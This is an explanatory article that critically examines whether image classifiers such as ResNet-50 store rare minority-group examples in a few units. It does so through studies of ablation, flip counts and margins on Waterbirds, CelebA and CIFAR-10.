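# Do neural networks store common examples across the whole network and rare examples in a few units?

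## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network that classifies photographs uses layers of simple computing elements, called units, to compute a score for every possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between units until the network labels most of its training examples correctly. Some kinds of example usually appear thousands of times in the training data and others only a few dozen times, and a network with excellent average accuracy often fails on the rare kinds. One proposed explanation is that the network recognises common examples using units spread throughout it, and rare examples using only a few. If so, a little damage to the network, or a small change in the input, should reduce accuracy on rare examples first.

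*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) states this idea most directly. The researchers argue that the entire network memorises majority examples, and so it also does well on new majority examples. In their account, only "a limited set of critical neurons" memorises minority examples, and the network does badly on new minority examples because that set is so small. Their main evidence is that disabling up to three units changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on minority groups, but by at most about 2 on majority groups.

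The question combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Some of its terms are also ambiguous. You et al. define "spurious memorisation" as accurate prediction of minority training examples by memorising them in a certain part of the model. Because this definition already includes location, testing whether memorisation is localised requires a definition that leaves location out.

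### The two datasets

You and colleagues worked with two collections of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined the groups in both collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from one photo collection onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake background and 95% of landbirds on a forest background. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning it goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Its spurious feature is gender.

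Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of the two labels and the two values of the spurious feature. The training counts below come from slides by You, Dai and colleagues, *The Silent Majority*.

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
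| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1% |

"Rare" is relative here. Blond men are a minority group in CelebA, even though they outnumber the waterbirds on water in Waterbirds, which are a majority group. In each minority group, relying on the spurious feature gives the wrong label, and far more examples with the same label have the opposite feature. CelebA also differs from Waterbirds in that gender is misleading mainly for one group, blond men, because men and women are about equally common among people who aren't blond.

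Average accuracy hides failures on groups this small. A network could mislabel every waterbird on land and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy on data with the training proportions. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training, which minimises the average error over all training examples, to ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. Accuracy on the training examples reached at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On test photographs, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, while worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. The storage explanation is meant to explain why the gap between training and test accuracy is large for the minority and small for everyone else.

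The worst group can change from one trained network to the next. In the article by You and colleagues it is landbirds on water, at 35.68% on test data, and in their slides it is waterbirds on land, at 38.35%. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so each bird accounts for 1.8 percentage points of that group's training accuracy, and a shift of a few points reflects two or three photographs.

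### Units, removals and margins

In most of these experiments, a unit is what the experimenter removes. In ordinary layers, it is a single neuron. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, it is a whole channel, meaning one learned filter that the network sweeps across the image to map where a pattern occurs. In a layer with 256 input channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each output channel has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 weights, so "three neurons" in a ResNet-50 can mean several thousand weights.

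Ablation means setting a unit's output or weights to zero and measuring what changes. The experimenter can measure accuracy over a whole group of examples, or remove units one after another, most important first, until the prediction on a single example changes. The number of units removed by then is the example's flip count. A low flip count does not prove that few units store the example, because the count also depends on the example's margin.

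The margin is the score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. Suppose a network has 100 units, each of which adds 0.1 to the margin or subtracts 0.1 from it. For a common example, all 100 units favour the right label, so the margin is 10 and the prediction stays the same after any 99 units are removed. For a rare example, such as a waterbird pictured in a forest, 55 units favour the right label and 45 oppose it. The margin is 1, and removing 11 of the helpful units flips the prediction. The rare example is much more fragile, but it is no more concentrated in the ordinary sense, because all 100 units still respond to it as strongly as they do to the common one. Conflicting evidence is enough to produce this kind of fragility, and minority groups have such evidence by construction.

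### What counts as memorised

The standard definition compares two training runs. As Feldman and Zhang (2020) explain in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, a training algorithm memorises an example's label if its prediction on that example changes significantly once the example joins the training set. Written out, the score for example *i* is

mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i*, trained without *i*),

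where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it saw it. A score near 0 usually means that other examples already taught the network what it needed, though a network that gets the example wrong either way also scores 0.

A test of the storage claim needs a definition like this one, which does not mention units or layers. However, estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred training runs without that example, and each further example needs its own hundred. Feldman and Zhang avoid this by training many networks on random subsets of the data and comparing those that included an example with those that did not. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports a check of the same kind, which used 100 networks, each trained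 on 32,000 of 40,000 examples, to score every training example that contained a 9, a digit made deliberately rare. The score there measures the change in training loss (the error that training minimises) rather than in accuracy, so it can exceed 1. The mean was 2.41, the standard deviation 7.54 and the maximum 80.38, so the examples with the rare digit were not all equally memorised, and a few of them probably account for much of the average.

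To save computation, many experiments use mislabelled examples in place of rare ones. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) mostly give a random wrong label to 10% of the training examples. A network that outputs such a label has almost certainly memorised it, since nothing else in the data supports it. An atypical example, however, has a correct label and looks unlike most of its class. A frog labelled "truck" contradicts all the other frogs, but a waterbird in a forest still has a waterbird's bill, so the network can use what it learned about bills from other examples. Results on mislabelled examples may carry over to rare ones, but this needs to be tested.

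You and colleagues use a looser test at the level of the group, which is whether the network does better on minority examples in training than on new ones. Under the stricter definition, the with-and-without score averaged over a group is training accuracy minus accuracy on examples left out of training. Test accuracy should be close to the latter, so the gap between training and test accuracy roughly gives the average score. In their Waterbirds network, training and test accuracy were 69.64% and 56.98% for waterbirds on land, and 47.83% and 35.68% for landbirds on water, which gives average scores of about 0.13 and 0.12. The network got 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land right in training, and would probably have got some 32 right without having seen them. It got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training, so it did not memorise the labels of those examples. The network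 that Sagawa and colleagues trained until it fitted everything is a better example of memorisation, with an average score near 0.4 in its worst group. You and colleagues kept the version of their network with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which may be why theirs stopped short of a full fit.

### Concentrated, scattered, redundant

The word "distributed" can refer to either concentration or placement. Concentration is how few units carry the information about an example. Placement is where those units lie, whether together in one layer or scattered through the network. Earlier work by Baldock et al. and by Stephenson et al. (both 2021) put memorisation in the last few layers, which is a statement about placement. Maini et al. concluded instead that a small number of units does the memorising and that those units sit in many different layers, so the information is both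 concentrated and scattered. You et al. report the same pattern and describe memorisation as "distributed and localized", where "distributed" refers to placement and "localized" to concentration. The storage claim is about concentration, though placement matters to someone who hopes to remove a memory by retraining a single layer.

A network that uses many units is not necessarily safe against losing some of them. Suppose three units each output 0 or 1, all patterns are equally common, and the network's answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Engineers call this a parity code. The answer depends on every unit, and no two units reveal anything about it. If one unit is set to zero, the answer is wrong whenever that unit should have output 1, which is half the time, so the network does no better than guessing. Now suppose a network has three copies of one detector, say for a bill,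 and answers "yes" if any copy fires. Removing two of the copies does not change the answer. The copies are redundant, meaning that the same information is available from several sets of units, so losing one set does little harm.

Removing one unit at a time is misleading in both cases. Each unit in the parity code seems to hold the whole answer, while each of the three copies seems useless. If "memorised by the entire network" means only that many units take part, it gives no reason to expect robustness, and in the parity code wide participation makes the code less robust. The explanation works only if the phrase means that the network stores common examples redundantly.

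Much of this vocabulary comes from an older argument about brains. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told a joke about a neurosurgeon who deleted concepts from a patient's memory by destroying the corresponding cells, and "grandmother cell" has since been the name for the idea of one cell per concept. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, retell the story and trace a very similar idea to Jerzy Konorski two years earlier. Horace Barlow's 1972 paper on single units and perception argued for the importance of individual cells, and Maini and colleagues compare their own search for critical units to it. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) instead described distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother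 cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, add that a local code may assign a *group* of cells to one property. Such a code can be redundant, so knowing whether a code is local or distributed is not enough to tell whether it is fragile or robust.

### Four claims in one

With these terms the statement by You and colleagues comes apart into four claims:

1. Predictions on minority examples change after fewer removals than predictions on majority examples.
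2. The units responsible for minority predictions matter little to the majority.
3. The network encodes majority examples redundantly.
4. Concentration in few units causes the poor accuracy on new minority examples.

The first is a matter of counting, and it can be true without any concentration, as the network with 100 units shows. To test a claim about storage, an experiment has to compare minority and majority examples with similar margins, or at least report the margins.

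Margins complicate the second claim as well. Removing a unit may lower the scores of a majority example and a minority example by the same amount, yet flip only the minority label because only that example had a small margin. Judged by accuracy alone, a shared unit would then look specialised. You et al. also describe the critical units sometimes as holding minority examples and sometimes as holding spurious features, and these descriptions predict different results. A unit that detects forest should help the network classify landbirds on land and hinder it on waterbirds on land, so removing it should lower accuracy on the majority and, if anything, raise it on the minority.

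If a network still classifies majority examples correctly after losing three of its many thousands of units, that does not establish the third claim. Those examples might have large margins, or the three units might have contributed little to classifying them. Testing for redundancy requires a different experiment, such as removing many units, or splitting the units into separate sets and checking whether each set is enough by itself.

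The fourth claim is causal, and it is the one with practical consequences. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, found both low flip counts and poor test accuracy for blond men in CelebA. They said this was no direct evidence that one caused the other, and ran a separate experiment to look for the link. The rival explanation is that both have a common cause. For example, 56 photographs may be too few to teach a network what a waterbird looks like in a forest, in which case test accuracy would be poor however many units stored them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change how many units carry the minority examples while keeping the data, and the weight that training gives to each example, unchanged.

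## Counting the units behind a single prediction

Ideally, a flip count would be the smallest number of units whose removal changes a prediction. Finding that number exactly is impractical, because a network with 1,000 units has about 8 trillion sets of five. Maini and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. They removed the unit that seemed most important, reassessed the remaining units in the altered network, and repeated the process, never restoring a unit.

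### How the search works

The search starts from a trained network and one training example that the network gets right. Each round has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image five times, and average the network's outputs over the five noisy copies.
2. Take the loss on this example minus the average loss on a random batch of training examples, and compute how sensitive that difference is to each unit.
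3. Set the output of the most sensitive unit to zero.
4. Check the prediction. If it is still right, return to step 1 with the damaged network. If it is wrong, stop.

The number of rounds is the flip count. In symbols, each round removes the unit

(*l*, *j*)\* = arg max over *l*, *j* of [ ∇θₗ ( ℓ(F̄(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) − L̄ ) ]ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the image and its training label, F̄ is the network with its outputs averaged over the noise, ℓ is the loss on one example, and L̄ is the average loss on the batch. θₗ stands for the weights of layer *l*, and *j* picks out one unit in that layer.

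The search subtracts L̄ because damaging the whole network would easily flip any prediction. The subtraction makes the search favour units that matter more to this example than to others. The noise is a precaution against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly, in a carefully chosen way, so that the network misclassifies them. Without the noise, a gradient-based search might exploit the same weakness and find units that matter only for the exact pixels of one image. Maini and colleagues averaged each example's count over 30 training runs, so the count describes how an example tends to fare under a training recipe rather than in one network.

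A greedy count is only an upper bound, since a better search might flip the same prediction with fewer removals. The difference can be large. *Finding NeMo* (2024) describes a search for the units behind copied training images in an image generator. It reports a median of 4 units for one type of prompt, but 26.5 without the search's refinement stage.

The gradient is also an imperfect guide to the effect of a removal, because it measures the effect of changing a weight slightly, whereas removal sets the weight to zero. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested a related use of gradients in 12-layer language models. They forced each model to memorise wrong labels in two known layers, then ranked the layers by the size of their gradients. The top-ranked layer was one of those two just over 60% of the time. Mistakes like this can't produce a false flip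 in the search by Maini and colleagues, because step 4 checks the actual prediction. But they can make the search longer, and if they are more common for some kinds of example than for others, they will distort the comparison between those kinds.

Two practical limits also affect how widely the counts apply. In a linear layer, the search removes a single weight rather than a whole channel, so the same count can represent very different amounts of damage. The method also requires a model that predicts labels. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) points out that an image encoder trained without labels has no discrete answer that a removal could change. Adding a classifier would require labels, which this kind of training doesn't use.

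### Counts for mislabelled photographs

Maini and colleagues ran the search on ResNet-9, a small relative of ResNet-50. They had trained it for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with their usual 10% of labels wrong. They measured flip counts for 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled examples. Flipping a clean example took 15.7 removals on average, while flipping a mislabelled one took 5.1. More than 90% of the mislabelled examples flipped after fewer than ten removals.

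Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also 10% higher, on average, after a mislabelled example had flipped than after a clean one had. This fits the idea that a few units hold the wrong label and do little else. However, the network lost three times as many units in the clean case, which should do more damage whatever the units do. A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of units.

Part of the gap in flip counts may come from the search objective. A unit that helps the network recognise one clean frog usually helps it recognise other frogs, so removing it raises the batch loss as well as the loss on that frog, and the subtraction lowers the unit's ranking. This penalty is smaller for a frog labelled "truck", because the units behind the odd label do little for other examples and may even harm them. The search can then select the most effective units first. If so, clean examples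 have high counts partly because the search passes over the units they depend on most. Repeating the search without the batch term would show how much of the gap remains.

Maini and colleagues suggest using the flip count to find wrong labels in a dataset. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 0.89, which means that a random mislabelled example has a lower count than a random clean one 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They compared it with two measures of difficulty that don't involve counting units. The AUC was 0.87 for how late in training the network learns an example, and 0.93 for how quickly the network forgets the example once training continues without it. Since these measures do about as well, the flip count's success at this task is weak evidence that few units store the example.

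### Removing the memory of a whole layer

The search found critical units in much the same layers for clean and mislabelled examples. Maini and colleagues also concluded from two tests on whole layers that no single layer does the memorising.

Layer rewinding returns one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier pass through the data and leaves the other layers unchanged. In this experiment, the network had learned the wrong labels of fewer than 20% of the mislabelled examples before the 30th pass. If one layer held the memory of those examples, restoring its weights from before that point should erase it. Rewinding the final layers had little effect. Rewinding some other layers did lower accuracy on the mislabelled examples, but which layers mattered depended on the network and the data. In ResNet-50, it was the third group of layers on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST, a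 collection of handwritten digits. The layers that mattered for mislabelled examples also mattered for clean ones, so the loss of accuracy might have had nothing to do with memorisation.

Layers also learn at different speeds, which makes them hard to compare. In layer retraining, the researchers therefore reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the rest, and trained that layer on only the clean examples for up to 20 passes. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled examples their wrong labels. Retraining didn't use those examples, so the rest of the network must have contained the information needed to reproduce the labels.

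When retraining fails to bring the wrong labels back, the result is harder to interpret, because the layer may have held the memory, or retraining may have found different weights that work equally well for clean examples but no longer fit the other layers. On MNIST, a network with a retrained fifth layer passed 70% accuracy on the mislabelled examples partway through retraining, then finished below 10%. Maini and colleagues say that such failures do not show that a layer was important. Yet on their project page they call layers 4 and 5 "more important for memorization" because of these failures.

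Dankers and Titov found much the same in text. They gave wrong labels to 15% of the training examples in 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and trained four language models on each task. Besides retraining layers, they swapped layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels. Changing one layer usually caused less than 15% as many errors on the memorised labels as changing all 12. In the two tasks they describe in detail, they had to change 7 to 10 layers to undo the memorisation fully. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, contrary to the older view that memorisation happens at the end of the network.

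These results make a flip count of five harder to interpret. Zeroing five carefully chosen units can change a label, but an experimenter can also reset an entire layer, retrain it on other examples, and get the label back. Dankers and Titov warn that a local change to the weights may leave memorised information in place even when the predicted label flips. The critical units may be the easiest place to interrupt a memory even if they don't hold all of it.

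All the flip counts on CIFAR-10 are for clean and mislabelled examples. Maini and colleagues tested atypical examples only at the level of layers. They selected examples with a consistency score below 0.5 and added no wrong labels. The score estimates how often a network gets an example right without having trained on it. Rewinding again identified no single location. Retraining any one layer, even layer 4 or 5, on typical examples alone restored high accuracy on the atypical ones. The researchers concluded that memorisation of atypical examples is "a more dispersed phenomenon" than memorisation of wrong labels.

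Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to testing rare examples, and it doesn't support the idea that the network keeps them in one place. The network could still store them in a handful of units spread over many layers. The result is also partly due to ordinary generalisation. Networks that haven't seen an example with a score of 0.4 still get it right 40% of the time, so a retrained layer could handle some atypical examples without having memorised them.

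### Counts for blond men in CelebA

Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the unit-level search to rare, correctly labelled examples. They trained ResNet-50 on CelebA and compared 100 blond men, the minority group, with 100 people from the other groups. The search generally required removing considerably fewer units for the blond men. Removing a blond man's critical units also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than removing those of someone from another group. As on CIFAR-10, they had removed fewer units in the minority case, so the smaller drop in accuracy is hard to interpret.

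Even so, the result is odd if one small set of units serves the whole minority group. Among new photographs, the network does worst on those of blond men. If it also did worst on blond men in the training photographs after the removals, then the units behind one blond man's prediction were not especially important to the predictions for other blond men. The critical units would then be specific to individual photographs rather than shared by the group.

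To look for a link between these units and poor test accuracy, Nanfack and Belilovsky removed the critical units for each of the 100 blond men in turn and measured worst-group accuracy on the test photographs. It improved in about 75% of cases. Each removal changed one blond man's prediction to "not blond", but a general shift towards that answer is unlikely to explain the improvement, because it would have lowered accuracy on new blond men. The units seem to have helped the network classify a particular training photograph but made it less accurate on new ones, as memorised detail might. The finding motivated FairDropout, a training method that assigns memorisation to chosen units.

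But they do not report what happens after removing the same number of random units, or the units critical to people in other groups. Worst-group test accuracy in this network levelled off at around 45%, and many kinds of disturbance might improve on that. If removing random units also helped 75% of the time, the finding would not be evidence for or against memorisation. If it helped only half the time, the finding would be good evidence that these particular units harm the minority, but it would still not show that they do so because they are few, as the storage explanation requires.

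### A low flip count without concentration

Margins alone can produce a low flip count, as in the earlier network of 100 units. A smaller network of 35 units shows how large the gap can be. In it, 20 units recognise the bird and 15 recognise the background. Each unit adds 1 to the margin when it favours the right label and subtracts 1 when it opposes that label.

| | Majority image | Minority image |
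|---|---|---|
| 20 bird units | +20 | +20 |
| 15 background units | +15 | −15 |
| Margin | 35 | 5 |
| Removals that bring the margin to zero | 35 | 5 |

The flip counts differ by a factor of seven, more than twice the ratio Maini and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, even though the same 20 units recognise the bird in both images.

The pattern of side effects also appears here. Removing five bird units brings the minority image's margin to zero but leaves the majority image with a margin of 30, so the majority prediction doesn't change. Bringing the majority image's margin to zero requires removing every unit, which leaves nothing to classify other images. A network with no specialised units would therefore show low flip counts and small side effects for rare examples, provided that those examples have small margins.

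Mislabelled and minority examples probably have small margins in the real experiments, because both come with evidence against their labels. The ResNet-9 also learned most of the mislabelled examples after the 30th of 50 passes, which left less time for their margins to grow.

If the contributions of the units simply add up, and each helpful unit contributes about *c*, then

flip count ≈ margin / *c*.

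A count can be low because the margin is small or because *c* is large, and only a large *c* suggests concentration. In the 35-unit network, *c* is 1 for both images. Real networks are more complicated because removing a unit in one layer changes what later layers receive, but an experimenter can still measure how much each removal reduces the margin.

The most direct control is to compare examples with the same margin. Suppose a third image also has a margin of 5, but one unit supplies all of it and the other 34 contribute nothing. Removing that unit brings the margin to zero, whereas the minority image takes five removals, and this difference reflects concentration. Matching on margin alone can still mislead, though. A very faint majority image might activate all 35 units at a seventh of their usual strength. Its margin would also be 5, but it would take 35 removals to reach zero, because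 no unit subtracts from the margin. An experimenter should therefore record how much the units add to the margin and how much they subtract from it, as well as the margin itself.

Removing units at random is another useful control, especially when the number removed is small. After any four removals from the 35-unit network, the minority image still has a margin of at least 1, so its prediction cannot change. For the image that depends on one unit, four random removals include that unit about 11% of the time. The contrast is less clear with more removals. After ten random removals, the minority image's prediction flips about 9% of the time and the majority image's never does, even though the network stores neither image in just a few units. Random damage can therefore affect rare examples first only because their margins are smaller.

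Neither Maini and colleagues nor Nanfack and Belilovsky report a comparison at equal margins or a test with random removals. In another study, You and colleagues measured accuracy over whole groups instead of counting removals for single examples. They tried replacing weights with random values and adding noise to them, but only in units they had already selected as critical, so they have no comparison with randomly chosen units either. Small margins are a likely problem in their experiment too, because even in training their network got many minority examples wrong, but fewer than 3% of majority examples.

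Checking the margins would need no new method. Anyone repeating the search can record each example's margin before the first removal, then see whether mislabelled or minority examples still flip sooner than others that started with the same margin.

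## Removing the most influential units from Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers

A flip count is the number of removals needed to change one prediction. You et al. instead removed a fixed number of units, usually one to three, and measured how much accuracy changed on each group. They mostly used a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 channels in its convolutional layers, so three units are about 0.01% of them.

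### Choosing the units and damaging them

The researchers chose units by two rules. The first uses the gradient of the loss. For unit *i*, with weights **z**ᵢ, and group *j*, with training examples *D*ⱼ, they compute

**v**(*i*, *j*) = ∂L(*f*(θ, *D*ⱼ)) / ∂**z**ᵢ

where *f* is the network, θ stands for all its weights, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. If **v**(*i*, *j*) is large, a slight change to unit *i* would change the loss on group *j* a lot. For each group they take the *k* units with the largest gradients, so every group has its own list. The second rule takes the *k* units with the largest weights, which gives one list for all groups.

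They then set the chosen units to zero and compute the change in accuracy:

Δacc(*j*) = | acc(*D*ⱼ, *f*(θ)) − acc(*D*ⱼ, *f*(**m**ⱼ ⊙ θ)) |

The mask **m**ⱼ multiplies the chosen units by zero and all others by one. The vertical bars make Δacc an absolute value, so it gives the size of a change but not its direction.

In two variants, they replaced the units' weights with random values centred on zero, or added random noise to the existing weights, instead of zeroing the units. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. They also ran a version in which they removed the top units of one convolutional layer at a time.

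### Larger shifts for the minority

With the gradient rule, the largest shift in a minority group was 11.96 percentage points, after two units were removed. The largest shift in a majority group was 2.15 points, after three were removed. Replacing the weights with random values of standard deviation 0.005 shifted the minority groups by 2 to 12 points and the majority groups by 0 to 2.6. Adding noise had much smaller effects, but still affected the minority groups more. The layer-by-layer removals also shifted the minority groups more. You et al. report that the results for the minority group in CelebA agree with those on Waterbirds.

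This agreement deserves some weight, because a quirk of one selection rule, one kind of damage or one dataset would be unlikely to produce the same ordering every time. The experiments are not fully independent, though. As the researchers note, random replacement approaches zeroing as the standard deviation shrinks. The two selection rules also overlap, since most units in the top 0.01% by one measure are in the top 5% by the other, although that 5% is still about 1,300 units, so the rules need not pick the same three. Finally, every version compares groups that started at very different accuracies, so any bias from the starting level would appear in all of them.

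The layer-by-layer result fits the idea that minority predictions are fragile, but it fits less well with the claim that networks store rare examples in a few units. The sensitive units lay in many layers, including early ones. If removing three units from any of several layers can shift minority accuracy, more units matter to the minority than that claim suggests.

You et al. also removed from one to ten units, chosen by the weight-size rule. Accuracy always changed more on the minority groups than on the majority groups, but the changes did not grow steadily with the number of units removed. Removing the largest unit changed accuracy by 1.00 point on landbirds on land and 4.90 points on landbirds on water. Removing the two largest changed it by 0.57 points and less than 4 points. The second removal seems to have undone some of the damage from the first, perhaps because the two units pushed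 the scores in opposite directions. If each critical unit held its own share of the minority's memories, a second removal should usually have added to the damage.

### What the percentages mean in photographs

Among the 56 waterbirds on land, shifts of 3.57, 7.15 and 10.72 percentage points correspond to 2, 4 and 6 photographs. Among the 184 landbirds on water, one photograph equals 0.54 points, so the headline shift of 11.96 points corresponds to 22 photographs. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) both confirm the count of 184.

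The table converts the results of removing the single unit with the largest weights.

| Group | Training photographs | Right before removal | Shift in points | Shift in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,405 | 1.00 | 35 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 88 | 4.90 | 9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 39 | 3.57 | 2 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,032 | 0.38 | 4 |

The largest effect, counted in photographs, is on the biggest majority group. This is also true in the headline comparison, where a majority shift of 2.15 points is about 75 landbirds on land or 23 waterbirds on water, compared with 22 photographs in the minority group. Percentages are the right measure of how vulnerable a typical member of each group is, but they can obscure the fact that these units affect at least as many majority photographs as minority ones. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that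 the units exist mainly for the minority.

All these counts are net, so a shift of two photographs could mean the network lost two, or lost ten and gained eight.

Small groups cause a similar problem in an experiment in You and colleagues' slides. They rewound each layer in turn by 5 to 40 passes, and called a layer "sensitive" for a group if this changed the group's accuracy by 1%. Minority groups had more sensitive layers. But one changed prediction is enough to cross that threshold for waterbirds on land, and two for landbirds on water, whereas landbirds on land need 35. The minority groups would probably have had more sensitive layers even if every layer mattered equally to every group.

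### Training accuracy or test accuracy?

The article contradicts itself about which photographs it used to measure accuracy. The results section says that all group accuracies in the ablation experiments come from the training set, but the methods section says twice that all accuracies in the article come from the test set. The difference matters because a network can memorise only the photographs it was trained on.

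The results section correctly states that the starting accuracies on the two minority groups were measured on training photographs. The accuracies, 47.83% and 69.64%, match 88 of 184 and 39 of 56 training photographs. *Mind the GAP* reports 2,255 and 642 test photographs for the same groups, and no whole number of correct classifications out of either total rounds to the corresponding percentage.

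The separate test accuracies, 35.68% and 56.98%, don't correspond to whole numbers of test photographs either. They may be averages over several trained networks. If so, the training and test figures aren't quite comparable, so small differences between them mean little.

### A network that had not learned its minority examples

Before any units were removed, the network got 113 of the 240 minority photographs wrong, so it had not memorised their labels. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues' network fitted every minority photograph. Their worst-group training accuracy was this low only when they restricted training. It was 35.7% with a strong penalty on large weights and 7.1% after a single pass through the data. The network in the ablation study also looks weak compared with another in the same article. Its worst-group test accuracy was 35.68%, while the standard network that You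 and colleagues use as a baseline for their fine-tuning method reached 64.02%. A fully fitted network would have been a fairer test of the claim about where examples are stored.

The low starting accuracy also makes large shifts more likely, because when the network is right about half the time on a group, many of that group's photographs are probably close to the boundary between the two labels. The earlier example with 35 units showed this effect for single images, and we can use the published baselines to estimate it for whole groups.

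Suppose the right label's lead over the wrong one, which is negative when the network is wrong, follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in all four groups. Each group's starting accuracy then determines its mean lead. If every lead in all four groups falls by the same amount, a drop of about 0.31 standard deviations is enough to lower accuracy on landbirds on water by 11.96 points.

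| Group | Accuracy before | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 47.83% | 12.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.64% | 11.5 |
| Landbird on land | 97.34% | 2.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.63% | 2.3 |

The majority groups lose 2.3 to 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2.15 that You and colleagues observed. Equal damage to every photograph therefore reproduces the contrast between 12 and 2 points almost exactly, without any units that specialise in the minority. Real leads may not follow bell curves or have equal spreads, so this doesn't prove that the damage was equal. But the contrast in accuracy is weak evidence for specialised storage until someone measures the leads.

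The gradient rule adds a further difficulty because it favours units that matter to photographs the network gets wrong or barely gets right. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right label. A photograph with *p* = 0.3, which the network gets wrong, contributes 70 times as much as one with *p* = 0.99. Among landbirds on land, misclassified or barely correct photographs are few and unusual, so the rule doesn't select for the units that support ordinary majority predictions.

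The methods section describes a selection procedure that would make this worse, in which the researchers collected the 256 worst-classified examples and computed gradients on a random 128 of them. If they drew these from the whole training set, the 256 would have included all 231 photographs that the network misclassified and only 25 that it classified correctly. Units chosen this way would be those most relevant to the network's mistakes, and it is not obvious why they should store the examples it memorized.

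### Why the test accuracies matter

The better evidence for memorisation comes from comparing training with test accuracy. Damage to a general ability, such as recognising bills, should lower both, whereas damage to memories should lower only training accuracy. You et al. report that removing critical units lowered training accuracy on minority groups in nearly every version of the Waterbirds experiment, while test accuracy on the same groups stayed relatively stable.

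The largest shift, a fall of 11.96 points in training accuracy on landbirds on water, is about what one would expect if two removals had erased nearly all the memorisation in that group and nothing else. The network got 88 of the group's 184 training photographs right. At its test accuracy of 35.68%, it would have got about 66 right without having seen them, so it had probably memorised about 22. A fall of 11.96 points is also a loss of 22 photographs. The match may be a coincidence, since this was the most extreme of several results.

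Removing the units would not produce this pattern if it harmed the classification of every photograph equally. In the bell-curve calculation, the reduction that lowers training accuracy on landbirds on water by 12 points also lowers test accuracy on them by 10.7 points, or about 240 photographs, which would be hard to miss. If test accuracy did hold steady in the case with the largest training drop, those two units had an effect specific to the training photographs.

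Group size explains some of the difference in stability. Sagawa and colleagues gave the test set equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Suppose a removal changes the classifier's prediction for a tenth of the photographs in a group, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. Chance alone would then typically move accuracy by about 4.2 and 2.3 points in the training groups of 56 and 184, but by only about 1.2 and 0.7 points in the test groups of 642 and 2,255. Training accuracy would therefore look less stable than test accuracy even if the removals had nothing to do with memory.

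Absolute changes make this worse because chance gains and losses both count as effects, so averaging over repeated runs can't cancel them out. The signed changes, which the article also reports, are more informative. Chance could easily account for a shift of two photographs out of 56, but it can't account for a net loss of 22 out of 184, and chance alone would not make minority accuracy fall in nearly every version.

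Removing the critical units usually lowered minority accuracy, which is some evidence that they hold minority examples rather than spurious features. If the units mainly detected backgrounds, removing them should have raised minority accuracy.

The gap between training and test results under the gradient rule may also arise because the rule picks units by their effect on particular training photographs, and the experiment then measures the damage on the same photographs. With thousands of units to choose from and only 56 or 184 photographs, some units will happen to matter more to those photographs than to others like them. The weight-size rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use the photographs, so a stable test accuracy under that rule is better evidence of memorisation. A direct check would be to train the network without the 22 lost photographs and see whether it gets them wrong.

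Repeating the comparison on CelebA would be useful because, unlike in Waterbirds, the rare group is larger in the training set than in the test set. CelebA has 1,387 blond men in the training set and 180 in the test set, so one photograph changes the group's accuracy by 0.07 percentage points in training and 0.56 in testing. If training accuracy still changed more than test accuracy, small training groups could not be the reason.

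### Missing controls

The article has no comparison with randomly chosen units, but the slides include a table headed "non-critical neuron (control group)". For this table, You and colleagues zeroed between 0.01% and 3% (about 800 channels) of the units and found almost no change in any group.

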